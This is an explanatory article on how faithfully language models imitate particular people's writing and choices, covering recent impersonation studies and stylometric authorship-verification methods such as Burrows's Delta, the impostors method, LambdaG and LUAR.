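# Can language models imitate specific people? Measuring how faithfully they reproduce a person's writing and decisions

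## What it means to imitate a particular person

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can imitate how a particular person writes, answers questions and makes choices. Market researchers use this to try out surveys on simulated customers. Software companies want writing assistants that sound like their users, and a fraudster could send messages that sound like someone's manager or mother. How useful or dangerous these imitations are depends partly on how closely they match the real person. Researchers have only recently begun to measure this for ordinary people, as opposed to celebrities.

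*How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) tested whether six models could write a product review as a particular Amazon customer would. The models were current in January 2026 and included GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. For each of 100 customers, the model received three real reviews, about 2,100 words in all, and had to write a fourth of 600 to 900 words about a kind of product that none of the three covered. Whether the models succeeded depends on which of four possible meanings of success is used.

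### Four ways to succeed

The easiest standard to meet is that the new review might fool a reader. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) found that neither people nor machines could tell its generated product reviews from real ones. Its prompt specified a casual tone, varied length and an average of five mistakes in every ten reviews. But the reviews didn't imitate any particular customer, so readers only had to judge whether a human wrote them, not which human. That may be enough for a fraudster. Gupta and Ishihara similarly say of their own results that even the weaker models' reviews could mislead a recipient who has no reason to look closely at the style.

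The review might instead pass a statistical test. Stylometry measures writing style by counting or modelling features of text. One of its tasks is authorship verification, which means deciding whether two texts have the same author. Gupta and Ishihara ran such a test on every generated review, using a cutoff they had set on genuine pairs of reviews. Gemini 3 Pro's reviews passed 32.5% of the time, compared with 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 1.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Reviews from GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never passed.

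Even Gemini's third should be discounted heavily. Under each of two prompts, its reviews contained roughly 700 sentences copied word for word from the samples, even though one prompt expressly forbade copying. The human reviewers repeated 58 sentences between one half of their own reviews and the other. So a text can pass a test of style because it contains sentences that the imitated person actually wrote.

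A review also expresses an opinion, and an imitation can get the style right but the opinion wrong. *PeReGrINE* (Au and Lin, 2026) is a benchmark for generating reviews that are correct about the product and sound like the reviewer. The models saw only material that existed before the real review. When a model wrote a whole review in one go, it gave five stars in 85 of 100 cases, compared with 54 for the real customers. A customer's earlier reviews brought the output closest to that customer's habits, while product descriptions kept it closest to what buyers in general thought of the item.

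Finally, imitating a person can mean making the choices they would make, such as whether to buy a product. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) calls this decision fidelity and distinguishes it from sounding human. The study used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a verified payment. At several points in each conversation, a model wrote the customer's next message, and Chen compared it with what the customer actually wrote. The simulated messages closely matched those of customers who went on to pay. Customers who never paid showed resistance in 25.1% of the sampled messages, but their simulated versions did so in only 13.5% and spent far more of the conversation weighing up the purchase. Telling the model that it was free to lose interest mostly shifted the error to the simulated buyers, who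 became too cold.

Chen's test concerns a population of customers, and a model could match a population while getting every individual wrong. Predicting one person's exact next step is much harder. In *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted an online shopper's next action correctly only about 12% of the time, even though the behaviour they produced looked believable. Those models are old now, and the measure was strict, since it required the exact search query or the exact product clicked.

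### Fidelity and plausibility

Persona fidelity here means how closely a model's output matches what a particular real person would write, say or choose, and it is always checked against that person's own record. Plausibility is a weaker property, because a plausible answer is one that some similar person might give.

*Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that strangers and friends judged imitations of the same person differently. The study used more than ten years of a volunteer's private messages to build several simulations of the volunteer on a small model with 7 billion parameters. Judges then ranked the simulated replies and the volunteer's real reply by how likely each was to come from the volunteer. Five strangers, who had only a basic profile to go on, preferred one of the simulations to the real replies. Seven people who had been friends with the volunteer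 for at least three years ranked the real replies first more often than any simulation. With only one volunteer and twelve judges, the exact scores mean little, but the reversal is still informative because the two groups differed mainly in how well they knew the volunteer.

Surveys show the same gap with larger numbers. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared models' predictions of how members of a Dutch survey panel would answer questions with the answers those members gave. With no information about the person, GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of the answers on the panel's recurring questionnaires. It matched 53.1% when given 34 background facts, a summary of the person's earlier answers and the most relevant of those answers in full. The added information improved predictions for the group much more: the distance between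 the predicted and real spread of answers fell from 0.530 to 0.306, where zero means identical. Matching about half of a person's answers is weak evidence that a model has captured that person, because GPT-5.4 came close to that without knowing anything about them.

Much of the research on "personas" involves no real individual. *AI YOU Town* (2026) distinguishes simulations of demographic types, of fictional or public characters, and of real individuals. The usual failure is caricature for a demographic type and invention for a character, where the model fills gaps in its knowledge with events that never happened. Neither a type nor an invented character has a record, such as unpublished letters, against which to check the model's output.

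Role-play researchers therefore use the term differently. *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (2026) defines persona fidelity as how consistently an agent's behaviour reflects the psychological and stylistic characteristics of a target persona. Under that definition, a model could get a perfect score by consistently following a description that is wrong about the person.

### How a model writes, and why it has a style of its own

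A language model produces text one small piece at a time. The pieces, called tokens, are words or parts of words. Given everything so far, the model computes a probability for each possible next token; the program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole text w₁, w₂, …, wₙ is the product of these steps:

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

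Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, so that it assigns a higher probability to real text. A model with only this training is called a base model. Its ordinary behavior is already close to imitation. After three reviews full of capital letters and complaints about shipping, it assigns a higher probability to a similar fourth review.

Developers turn a base model into a chatbot that follows instructions by training it further, a stage called post-training. They use examples of good answers, people's preferences between answers, and often tasks whose results a program can check.

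The two main ways to make either kind of model imitate someone are prompting and fine-tuning. Prompted imitation puts instructions and writing samples into the model's input without changing its weights. The Amazon request worked like this, but such prompts can be more elaborate. *Few-Shot and Training-Free Review Generation via Conversational Prompting* (2025) instructs the model in one prompt to "impersonate me", and in a later message has it criticise its draft by comparing it with the user's past reviews and then write another. Fine-tuning trains the model further on one person's writings, which changes its weights.

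Fine-tuning a model and adding a person's old messages to its prompt seem to capture different things. In the messaging experiment by Guo and colleagues, fine-tuning helped more with everyday chat, where brevity and tone matter, while looking up old messages helped more with questions about opinions. When asked about favourite films, the fine-tuned model answered briefly and in the right manner, but its tastes were generic. The version with access to old messages named *The Lord of the Rings*, but in generic phrasing. Combining the two methods worked best.

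Whichever method is used, a post-trained model brings its own recognisable style, which is polished, hedged and tidily structured. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, attribute this style to the narrow range of post-training material, which developers select for being helpful, orderly and pleasing to raters. They had base models and their post-trained counterparts continue the same human-written openings. Pangram, an AI-text detector, flagged 98.5% of the post-trained models' continuations and 9.2% of the base models'.

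*Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines how one model, OLMo 32B, continued short stories at successive stages of its training. On stories from *The New Yorker*, the base model's style varied about six times as much from story to story as the human authors' did. By the last stage, it varied about half as much as theirs. The finished model also wrote in nearly the same style whatever the source of the story. Human stories from *The New Yorker*, a writing workshop and an amateur website lay up to 0.61 apart on the study's measure of style, but the model's continuations of them lay at most 0.01 apart. This is a problem for imitation, which requires a model to respond to such differences.

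A base model would not necessarily imitate a particular person well, because its output varies across many styles and the target's is only one of them. Post-training is also only part of the cause of the default style. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) compared 13 models, including base models, with human text on 24 features. Every model diverged on at least 15 features, and all of them began sentences with "However" more often than the human text did.

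A model's default style persists even when the model is told to write as somebody else. Gupta and Ishihara had six models each write reviews as 100 different people, then trained a classifier to tell whether a review came from a human or from one of the models, and which one. The classifier was correct about 87% of the time.

### Who the target is

A famous author's books may be in a model's training data, along with interviews, criticism and parodies. The model can then learn much of that author's style before anyone supplies a writing sample, and the author's name alone may be enough to elicit it. A private person has no such presence in the training data, so anything the model gets right about them, beyond what is true of people in general, has to come from the samples.

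Many of the earlier studies used canonical writers, politicians or celebrities, and their results are a poor guide to how well a model can imitate a customer who has written three reviews. Success with famous people is also harder to interpret, because the model may be recalling passages rather than composing in their style. Amazon reviews are public, so some may be in the training data too. Private messages, such as those of Guo and colleagues' volunteer, are a safer test.

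Writing samples from a private person show their idiolect, the habits of language peculiar to one person. These can be as small as a preferred contraction or a stock way of signing off. One of the Amazon reviewers wrote "And THAT is all that matters to me", and Gemini copied the sentence. Real people reuse phrases across unrelated products, but most of the models did so less than the reviewers they were imitating. The imitations therefore lacked part of the idiolect, though where the prompt banned copying, the ban partly explains this.

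A person's idiolect varies. On Gupta and Ishihara's scale, two reviews by the same person were 0.197 apart on average and two by different people were 0.371 apart, but the groups overlapped, so some people's reviews resemble each other no more than they resemble a stranger's. To limit this variation, the researchers chose the 100 most consistent writers from 2,144 candidates. Even within that group, five of the six models came closer to the more consistent writers. The pass rates of zero to a few per cent were therefore for writers who should have been comparatively easy to imitate.

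People also change with the situation. Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, draw on personality research which finds that one person's behaviour varies more across situations than people vary from one another. The same individual is careful in a meeting and joking at dinner. They write behaviour as

Y = f(τ, I, X) + ε

where τ stands for the person's stable traits, I for the identity that the situation brings out (employee, parent, friend), X for the situation itself and ε for noise. Most simulations store only a fixed portrait of the person, which covers τ. Harry and Feng prove, under two stated assumptions, that such a simulation cannot reproduce what is specific to one person's response to a situation, however detailed the portrait.

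This conclusion depends heavily on its assumptions. A model that reads a portrait and a situation together can infer some of the shift, especially if the samples show the person in several settings. The paper also tests what happens when its assumptions hold only roughly. Its alternative, which selects an identity before the model responds, has not solved the problem either, since the person-specific signal was near zero for every system tested. The difficulty seems real, but it is too early to call it a hard limit.

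People's answers also vary over time. When they take the same survey twice, two weeks apart, they do not give all the same answers. This inconsistency sets a human ceiling on the accuracy we can expect from a digital twin, a model that receives one person's data and answers new questions as that person would. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) cites a set of twins that scored 0.717 for accuracy, which was 87.7% of the human ceiling. The ceiling was therefore about 0.82, and a twin that scored much higher would match a person's answers more often than the person's own repeat answers did. People change more over longer periods. When Guo and colleagues gave their best simulation more of the volunteer's past messages, it improved until the messages went back about eight years. Beyond that, the scores levelled off and then fell a little, perhaps because the volunteer no longer wrote quite as they had in the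 oldest messages.

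## How stylometry measures an individual's writing style

Checking an imitation against a person's own writing requires features that stay fairly stable when the person changes subject but differ from one person to the next. The most useful are function words, such as "the", "of", "by" and "upon", which give a sentence its grammatical structure and reveal little about its subject.

### Function words and the Federalist Papers

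The classic case is the *Federalist Papers*. In 1787 and 1788, Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published 77 anonymous newspaper essays to persuade the people of New York to ratify the US Constitution. Historians agreed about who wrote most of them, but twelve could have been by either Hamilton or Madison. In *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, Mosteller and Wallace (1963) tried to determine who wrote those twelve by counting words.

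Hamilton and Madison wrote in the same elaborate style. Their sentences averaged 34.55 and 34.59 words, so sentence length did not help tell them apart. But Hamilton used "upon" about three times per thousand words, while Madison used it about once per six thousand. An essayist uses "upon" about as often when writing about taxes as when writing about courts. The frequency of "war", however, varied widely within each man's papers because it depends on the topic.

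In a preliminary analysis, Mosteller and Wallace chose 20 words using about half of the papers whose author they knew, then tested them on the other half. "Upon" separated the two authors slightly better in the second half than in the first. A group of more meaningful words, including "innovation" and "vigor", separated them by 2.7 standard deviations in the first half but only 0.9 in the second. Some drop is normal, because the words that work best in one set of papers do so partly by luck. But with a group of ordinary function words, the separation fell only from 3.5 to 2.5.

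The main analysis turned word counts into odds. Take "also", and suppose that Hamilton used it 0.25 times per thousand words and Madison 0.5 times (the paper's own simplified rates). A 2,000-word essay should then contain it 0.5 times on average if Hamilton wrote it, and once if Madison did. Call this expected number m. If the uses fall at random, the probability of exactly x uses is

P(x) = e^(−m) × m^x / x!

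For four uses of "also", this gives a probability of 0.00158 if Hamilton wrote the essay and 0.0153 if Madison did, which is about ten times higher. This factor of ten is a likelihood ratio. If the words occur independently of one another, multiplying the ratios for many words gives one ratio for the whole essay.

Mosteller and Wallace settled on 30 words, whose rates they estimated from about 94,000 words by Hamilton and 114,000 by Madison. The odds favoured Madison for all twelve disputed essays, least strongly for No. 55, where the lowest estimate was 210 to 1. "Upon" was the best single word for telling the two men apart, but eight very common words, such as "to", "of" and "by", together contributed more.

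The size of these odds depends heavily on the assumptions. The formula above holds each author's rate fixed. When Mosteller and Wallace let the rate vary from one piece of writing to the next, the odds for one of Hamilton's known papers shrank by a factor of about 22,000, although they still favored Hamilton. The method also compares only two answers, Hamilton alone or Madison alone, and it strongly favored Madison for two of the three essays that historians regard as joint work. So the result does not rule out that Hamilton helped write the disputed essays, as a minority of scholars still argue.

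Why people differ in such small words is less clear. *Grammar as a behavioral biometric* (Nini, Halvani and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation from cognitive linguistics. When a person uses a sequence of words often enough, they start to produce it by habit as a single unit. Which sequences become habits depends on what each person has heard, read and written. For example, one academic habitually writes "it is known that" where another writes "it is well established that". If this is right, function words identify people partly because writers hardly notice them. The success of methods that count function words fits the theory but doesn't prove it, since the counts would work equally well if the habits had some other origin.

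### Burrows's Delta

Burrows's Delta, which takes its name from the literary scholar John Burrows, uses the same kind of evidence without any probability theory. It is the mean absolute difference between two texts' standardised word frequencies. To standardise a frequency, one subtracts the average for a reference collection of texts and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how much those texts vary. The result, written z, is the number of standard deviations by which the text lies above or below the average. For n words, the Delta between texts X and Y is

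Δ(X, Y) = (|z₁(X) − z₁(Y)| + … + |zₙ(X) − zₙ(Y)|) / n

Here is an example with three words and invented counts. Every text is 1,000 words long.

| Word | Reference average | Standard deviation | Disputed text | Author A | Author B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 60 | 10 | 65 (z = 0.5) | 70 (z = 1.0) | 60 (z = 0.0) |
| of | 30 | 6 | 36 (z = 1.0) | 33 (z = 0.5) | 36 (z = 1.0) |
| upon | 1 | 1 | 3 (z = 2.0) | 3 (z = 2.0) | 0 (z = −1.0) |

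The disputed text differs from author A's by 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so Delta is 1.0 / 3 = 0.33. It differs from author B's by 0.5, 0 and 3, so Delta is 3.5 / 3 = 1.17. Author A is the much better match. The raw counts differ by a total of eight in both cases, so they would not have distinguished the two authors. Standardising gives a difference of three uses of "upon" more weight than a difference of three uses of "of", because the rate of "upon" normally varies little. Real comparisons use a hundred or more different words, so the result doesn't depend on a single word.

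Delta always produces a nearest candidate, even when the true author is not on the list. This is acceptable for authorship attribution, which means choosing among known candidates. An imitation has only one relevant candidate, the target, so the relevant test is authorship verification, in which a program classifies a text as the target's work or not.

### N-gram tracing and confusion by topic

*Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) applied six verification methods to machine imitations of private individuals. The methods include n-gram tracing, the impostors method, LambdaG and LUAR, which work in quite different ways.

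N-gram tracing is the simplest of these methods. A character n-gram is a run of n consecutive characters, counting spaces. The phrase "as far as I know" contains the nine-character run "as far as", then the run that starts one character later, and so on. The program lists the distinct runs in the disputed text and in the target's known writing, then divides the number of runs on both lists by the length of the shorter list. The result, called the Simpson coefficient, ranges from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (complete overlap). Zeng and Nini used runs of nine characters because that length had worked best with this coefficient in earlier tests.

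Two texts can share runs of characters because they share a subject. Nini and colleagues give the example of the four characters "f th", which occur in phrases that reflect grammar, such as "of the" and "if that", but also in phrases that reflect the subject, such as "elf theme" and "grief therapy". Longer runs can contain most of a product's name. Sentences copied from the samples, like those in Gemini 3 Pro's Amazon reviews, would also count as matches and raise the score.

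Nearly every method in this field has trouble separating style from topic. If one person only reviews cameras and another only reviews shampoo, a program can tell them apart perfectly by topic without learning anything about how either writes. It would then fail when the camera reviewer reviewed shampoo.

The usual remedy is to mask the content words. POSNoise keeps function words and punctuation, and replaces most nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with a part-of-speech label. "I got a new mascara that was impervious to makeup remover" becomes "I got a ADJECTIVE NOUN that was ADJECTIVE to NOUN NOUN". An older technique, TextDistortion, replaces the less common words with asterisks. When Nini and colleagues replaced the labels with asterisks in their own method, the results barely changed, which suggests that most of the useful information is in the words that remain.

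Masking removes a person's favourite nouns and adjectives, which are part of their idiolect. A good score on masked text is therefore evidence about grammar and punctuation, and an imitation could get one while using words that the target would never choose. Earlier tests of POSNoise, which Nini and colleagues summarise, found that it helped when the texts came from different domains but often hurt when they came from the same one.

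### The impostors method

The computer scientists Moshe Koppel and Yaron Winter published the impostors method in 2014 to test whether a particular person, the target, wrote a disputed text. The program receives the disputed text, the target's known writing and a set of texts by other people, the impostors. It measures whether the target's writing resembles the disputed text more than the impostors' writing does, then repeats the comparison many times, each time with a different random selection of features. An impostor's writing might resemble the disputed text on some features by chance, but the true author's writing should resemble it whichever features the program selects.

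Zeng and Nini used a version that favours impostors who already write like the target, which makes the target harder to pick out. They used 300 features, 100 impostors and 25 rounds. In each round, the program ranks the target's and the impostors' writing by similarity to the disputed text, and the target's ranks determine the final score.

The method depends on a good choice of impostors. In tests that Nini and colleagues cite, it was right in 92% of cases involving chat logs when the impostors' texts were also chat logs. Accuracy fell to 74% with blogs as impostors and to 54% with business emails or academic articles, which is close to guessing. This is probably because almost any two chat logs resemble each other more than either resembles an academic article, so the program accepts nearly everybody as the author. The results are also hard to explain to a court because they rest on the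 frequencies of thousands of short strings.

### LambdaG

Nini and colleagues introduced LambdaG, a method that uses likelihood ratios, as the *Federalist* study did, but applies them to sequences of words. It needs masked versions of the disputed text, the target's known writing and a reference collection of other people's writing.

From the target's writing, the program builds a small statistical model of grammar. Given up to nine preceding tokens in a sentence, this model assigns a probability to each possible next one, much as a language model does, although it learns only from counts in that person's text. The program then draws the same number of sentences at random from the reference collection and builds a second model from those. It repeats this step up to 100 times, to get a picture of how people in general write. For each token t in the disputed text, the score is

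λ(t) = average of log [ P(t | preceding tokens, target's model) / P(t | preceding tokens, reference model) ]

with the average taken over all the reference models. The scores for all the tokens add up to the score for the text.

Barlow, Nini and Manino (2026), in *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification*, illustrate this with "the cow jumped over the moon", which masking turns into "the NOUN VERB over the NOUN". Suppose the target's model gives "over" a probability of 0.04 after "the NOUN VERB", and the reference models all give it 0.01 (invented numbers). The ratio is 4, and its base-10 logarithm is about 0.6, so this word counts slightly in favour of the target. A word that the target would be less likely than others to use there gets a negative score. The total is the sum of these scores, so an analyst can colour each word by its contribution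 and see which habits most affected the result. One distinctive sequence was "enough to be" followed by an adverb and a verb.

Nini and colleagues compared LambdaG with seven other methods on twelve collections of English texts in which half the cases had matching authors. LambdaG came first on seven. It was right 92% of the time on Amazon reviews and 96% on chat logs, but only 77% on short Yelp reviews and 71% on news articles, which editors may have reworked. A poorly matched reference collection lowers its accuracy less than that of the impostors method. Even with academic papers as the reference for chat logs, its accuracy stayed above chance, though it fell by about 27 percentage points.

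A more specific weakness is that the sum counts the tenth use of a habit as fresh evidence, although a reader who has seen nine would expect another. Barlow and colleagues cite the case of Jamie Starbuck, who murdered his wife Debbie and then sent emails in her name. He had noticed that she liked semicolons, and he used even more of them than she did. With LambdaG, each semicolon could push the score further towards Debbie. Zeng and Nini recount that the linguists who worked on the case were not misled, because Debbie had used semicolons for a different grammatical purpose than he did.

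### LUAR

LUAR (Learning Universal Authorship Representations) replaces hand-picked features with a neural network that turns a text into a list of 512 numbers, called a style embedding. The most common version was trained on over 300 million Reddit comments by a million users. Contrastive training adjusts the network so that texts by the same person get similar embeddings and texts by different people get dissimilar ones. Drawing each person's comments from different times and conversations should make the network rely more on persistent writing habits than on passing topics.

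Once training is over, LUAR needs only the two texts. The usual measure of how far apart their embeddings a and b lie is the cosine distance:

d(a, b) = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The dot product a · b multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and |a| is the length of a as a vector. Two embeddings that point in the same direction have a distance of 0, however long they are, and two at right angles have a distance of 1.

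Nobody chose what the 512 numbers stand for, so it is hard to say why two texts came out close together. Part of the reason may be that they share a topic. *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023) warns that completely separating style from topic "may be beyond reach" for models of this type.

One collection that Nini and colleagues used severely tests whether a program relies on topic. The pairs by the same person match posts on a statistics forum with posts on a forum about academic life, while the pairs by different people come entirely from the statistics forum. A program that relied on topic would tend to get the answers backwards. LUAR, after further training on unmasked text, was right in 61% of cases, against 87% for LambdaG. On news articles, LUAR did better than LambdaG, with 81% against 71%. This may be because LUAR can use vocabulary that LambdaG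 ignores, but reporters also tend to return to the same subjects, so some of the advantage could come from topic.

LUAR's performance also depends on its training data. *Layered Insights* (2025) measured how often the right author appeared among LUAR's eight closest matches. On Reddit comments, a version trained on Reddit scored 70%, compared with 23% for one trained on Amazon reviews and 15% for one trained on fan fiction. The Reddit version transferred much better, scoring 72% on Amazon reviews, compared with 83% for the version trained on such reviews. This somewhat supports Gupta and Ishihara's use of a Reddit-trained LUAR to judge imitations of Amazon customers.

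### Cutoffs and AUC

Deciding from the distance between two texts whether one person wrote both requires a cutoff, below which the pair is accepted as the work of one author. Gupta and Ishihara set theirs using genuine reviews by 2,144 Amazon customers. They measured the distance within one pair of reviews by each customer and within an equal number of pairs by two different customers, then found the cutoff that best separated the two groups. They repeated this procedure ten times with new random pairs. The best cutoff was 0.265, between the average distances for the same author (0.197) and for different authors (0.371).

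Because the two groups overlap, every cutoff produces mistakes. Lowering the cutoff would accept fewer different-author pairs but reject more same-author pairs. To evaluate a method across all cutoffs, researchers plot the share of same-author pairs it accepts against the share of different-author pairs it accepts at each one. The area under this curve, called the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen same-author pair is closer than a randomly chosen different-author pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. LUAR scored 0.96 on the Amazon reviews, so it puts such pairs in the wrong order about four times in a hundred.

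A cutoff is valid only for the model and the kind of text it came from. Gupta and Ishihara also tested a repackaged version of LUAR, and its best cutoff was 0.396. Two reviews at a distance of 0.30 would count as the work of different people under the first version and of the same person under the second. Distances from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies used the same model and, preferably, similar texts.

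The Amazon cutoff is also lenient for the reviewers that the language models had to imitate. These reviewers were unusually consistent, and their selected reviews were only 0.131 apart on average. An imitation at a distance of 0.25 from a reviewer's texts would pass, although that is almost twice the average distance between the texts themselves. Reporting where an imitation falls between a stranger's score and the person's own score avoids some of this problem.

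### What a likelihood ratio says

In forensic work, a yes or no hides too much, because a text just inside the cutoff gets the same answer as one far inside it. Forensic scientists therefore prefer a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is under two explanations:

LR = P(evidence | the target wrote the text) / P(evidence | someone else wrote it)

A ratio of 1,000 means that the evidence is a thousand times more probable if the target wrote the text. It doesn't mean that the target is a thousand times more likely than not to be the author. That also depends on the odds before anyone examined the text:

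odds afterwards = odds beforehand × LR

In the "also" example, the evidence favoured Madison by ten to one. Mosteller and Wallace point out that a historian who started at 999 to 1 in favour of Hamilton should still favour Hamilton by about 100 to 1. Similarly, if 10,000 people were equally likely to have sent an anonymous message, a ratio of 1,000 in favour of one of them gives that person a probability of only about 9%. A linguist should report the ratio and leave the conclusion to the court, because the starting odds depend on the other evidence in the case.

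Most verification programs don't produce a usable likelihood ratio on their own. LambdaG's score has the form of a log-likelihood ratio, but its values are far too extreme. A base-10 logarithm of 4 means 10,000 to 1. Barlow and colleagues found many raw scores between 50 and 100, and one above 3,300. They suspect the scores are so extreme mainly because the method counts the same habit repeatedly.

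Calibration corrects this. Barlow and colleagues compare it to checking a weather forecaster, whose forecasts of a 70% chance of rain should be followed by rain 70% of the time. For authorship, an analyst runs the method on many pairs of texts whose authors are known, then fits a formula that shifts and stretches the scores until they match the real frequencies. The log-likelihood-ratio cost measures how well this has worked. It is 0 for a perfect system and 1 for one that provides no information, and it penalises ratios most heavily when they strongly favour the wrong conclusion. On academic papers, calibration reduced LambdaG's value from 18.0 to 0.885, which turned badly misleading results into weak evidence. On Amazon reviews, it fell from 1.6 to 0.30.

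Calibration pairs should resemble the case at hand, but there may be few similar texts for something like a threatening letter. Barlow and colleagues propose a shortcut that needs no such pairs. It multiplies LambdaG's score by the share of tokens in the masked text that occur only once, which shrinks the scores of repetitive texts the most. This did better than ordinary calibration in about 45% of their tests, so it looks like a reasonable substitute when suitable texts are scarce.

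### What the methods assume

All of these methods need enough text, because a habit that appears once in a thousand words may not appear at all in a short message. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (2026) tested LUAR on blogs and found an AUC of 0.76 with a single post but 0.96 with five. If a program can't tell an imitation from the real person using short texts, that is weak evidence that the imitation is good, because the program might not have been able to tell two real people apart either.

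The texts should also come from similar genres. People write differently in a review and in a text message, and this difference can easily look like a difference between authors in a stylometric test. If someone gives a model a person's emails and asks it for a speech, a low score could mean that the imitation is poor, or only that speeches are unlike emails. Comparing the output with the person's real speeches would show which is true, but most people have never written a speech.

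Until recently, researchers could also assume that a human had written the text. This assumption matters most for methods such as LUAR. Zeng and Nini found that GPT-4o's imitations used a wider range of words and repeated themselves less than the people they imitated. LUAR rejected these imitations more reliably than genuine texts by other people, and Zeng and Nini suggest that it may be detecting machine writing as well as authorship. This is plausible, because *Multi-author style detection with stylistic embeddings* (2026) cites earlier work in which features learned from human authors also helped distinguish machine text from human text. A bad LUAR score might therefore reflect a general machine style more than a failure to pick up the target's habits.

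A likelihood ratio can overstate the evidence that the target wrote a text if its reference texts include no imitations. The alternative explanation, that someone else wrote the text, is normally based on texts by people writing as themselves. A language model imitating the target from messages in its prompt is a very different alternative, because it may reproduce some of the target's habits.

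## Designing a test of imitation that cannot be passed by accident

A similarity score of 0.5 between an imitation and a person's real writing could be good or terrible, depending on how similar the person's own texts are to each other and to texts by strangers. Sawant (2026), in *PERSONALBENCH*, measured both similarities for a group of bloggers, then scored a model's imitations of them in several ways. The scores disagreed so much that the study also shows how such tests go wrong.

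### The PersonalBench experiment

PersonalBench uses posts that 50 bloggers wrote between 1999 and 2004. For each blogger, a language model summarised five posts in a sentence or two, with instructions not to copy the blogger's wording. Qwen 3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, then wrote a new post from each summary under four conditions:

- No personalisation: the model received only the summary.
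- Few-shot: it also received five of the blogger's other posts and an instruction to match their style.
- Profile: it received a description of the blogger's style, which it had written earlier from up to ten posts, but none of the posts themselves.
- Contrastive: it received three of the blogger's posts, three posts by other people as styles to avoid, and figures such as the blogger's average sentence length.

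This produced 1,000 texts. Sawant pooled each blogger's five generated texts in a condition and compared them with five real posts. The main score was the cosine similarity between their LUAR style embeddings, so a higher number means a closer match. A different language model, GLM-4 32B, checked each text for five of the blogger's style traits and, in a separate step, judged whether the same person could have written the text and a real post. A simpler program compared the frequencies of 60 function words.

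| Text compared with the blogger's posts | LUAR similarity | Traits present | Judged same author | Function-word similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real posts by other bloggers | 0.626 | 0.390 | 7% | 0.695 |
| No personalisation | 0.484 | 0.384 | 22% | 0.741 |
| Few-shot | 0.508 | 0.433 | 31% | 0.749 |
| Profile | 0.502 | 0.542 | 29% | 0.761 |
| Contrastive | 0.494 | 0.447 | 36% | 0.752 |
| Real posts by the same blogger | 0.756 | 0.427 | 30% | 0.742 |

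Sawant had already reported this experiment in April 2026, in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization*. The results are the same, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence. The April paper describes the few-shot condition as having no explicit instruction to imitate, but the August paper prints the prompt, which contains one.

### Floor and ceiling

The first and last rows of the table give each score a scale. The different-author floor is what two unrelated people's texts reach, and the same-author ceiling is what one person's texts reach with each other. An imitation's position between them is

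rescaled score = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

This is 0 for a text that resembles the target no more than a stranger's writing does, and 1 for a text that matches as well as the target's own. The best condition on LUAR was few-shot, which gives

(0.508 − 0.626) / (0.756 − 0.626) = −0.118 / 0.130 ≈ −0.9

The negative value means that the imitations resembled the blogger's posts less than posts by another blogger chosen at random did. The samples still improved the model's score slightly, from about −1.1 without any information about the blogger. Even this gain is uncertain, because the scores for the four conditions lie within 0.024 of each other and each has a margin of error of about 0.02. A test therefore needs the unpersonalised texts as a third reference point to show whether the samples helped at all.

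The reference points must also come from the same amount of text as the imitations. When Sawant compared single posts instead of groups of five, the floor fell from 0.626 to 0.398. Pooling several texts averages out their differences, which raises the similarity even between different authors. Comparing a single generated post with the five-post floor would therefore make the imitation look far worse than it was.

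They should come from the right people too. Gupta and Ishihara reported distances rather than similarities, but the same formula applies to them. With their averages for Amazon reviewers in general, Gemini 3 Pro scores about 0.41, Claude Opus 4.5 about −0.03 and Grok 4.1 Fast about −0.68. But the models had to imitate unusually consistent reviewers. If the ceiling comes from those reviewers' own texts, Gemini's score drops to about 0.30.

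The function-word column shows how a model can pass a test by accident. The floor is 0.695 and the ceiling is 0.742, so the unpersonalised texts, at 0.741, get a rescaled score of 0.98. This makes the model look like a nearly perfect imitator, although it was given none of the blogger's writing. Sawant suggests that language models use function words at roughly average rates whatever the prompt. An average text can be closer to each member of a group than the members are to each other, just as the centre of a circle is closer to every point on the rim than most of those points are to one another. If a paper reported only this measure, without the control, readers would conclude that language models can already imitate people faithfully.

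### Prompts that leak the answer

A prompt that gives the model a topic can also leak the target's style if it quotes their real writing. When Sawant used the first sentence of a real post as the prompt, the judge accepted 50% of the unpersonalised texts as the blogger's work, because the sentence gave the model some of the blogger's vocabulary, punctuation and tone. With neutral summaries as prompts, this fell to 22%. The leak also reversed one comparison, since the few-shot texts showed more of the blogger's traits than the unpersonalised ones when the prompts were summaries, but fewer when they were first sentences.

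The remaining 22% is about three times the 7% rate for real posts by other bloggers. A likely reason is that the judge compared each generated text with the post that the summary described, so both were about the same topic, while posts by two random bloggers usually are not. The judge had instructions to ignore topic, but a model may not be able to do that reliably.

Zeng and Nini controlled for topic more strictly. Within each collection of texts, they had GPT-4o rewrite the same source text in the style of every target. Since the content was always the same, it could not explain differences between the targets' scores. But somebody else wrote the source text, and some of that person's phrasing may survive the rewriting.

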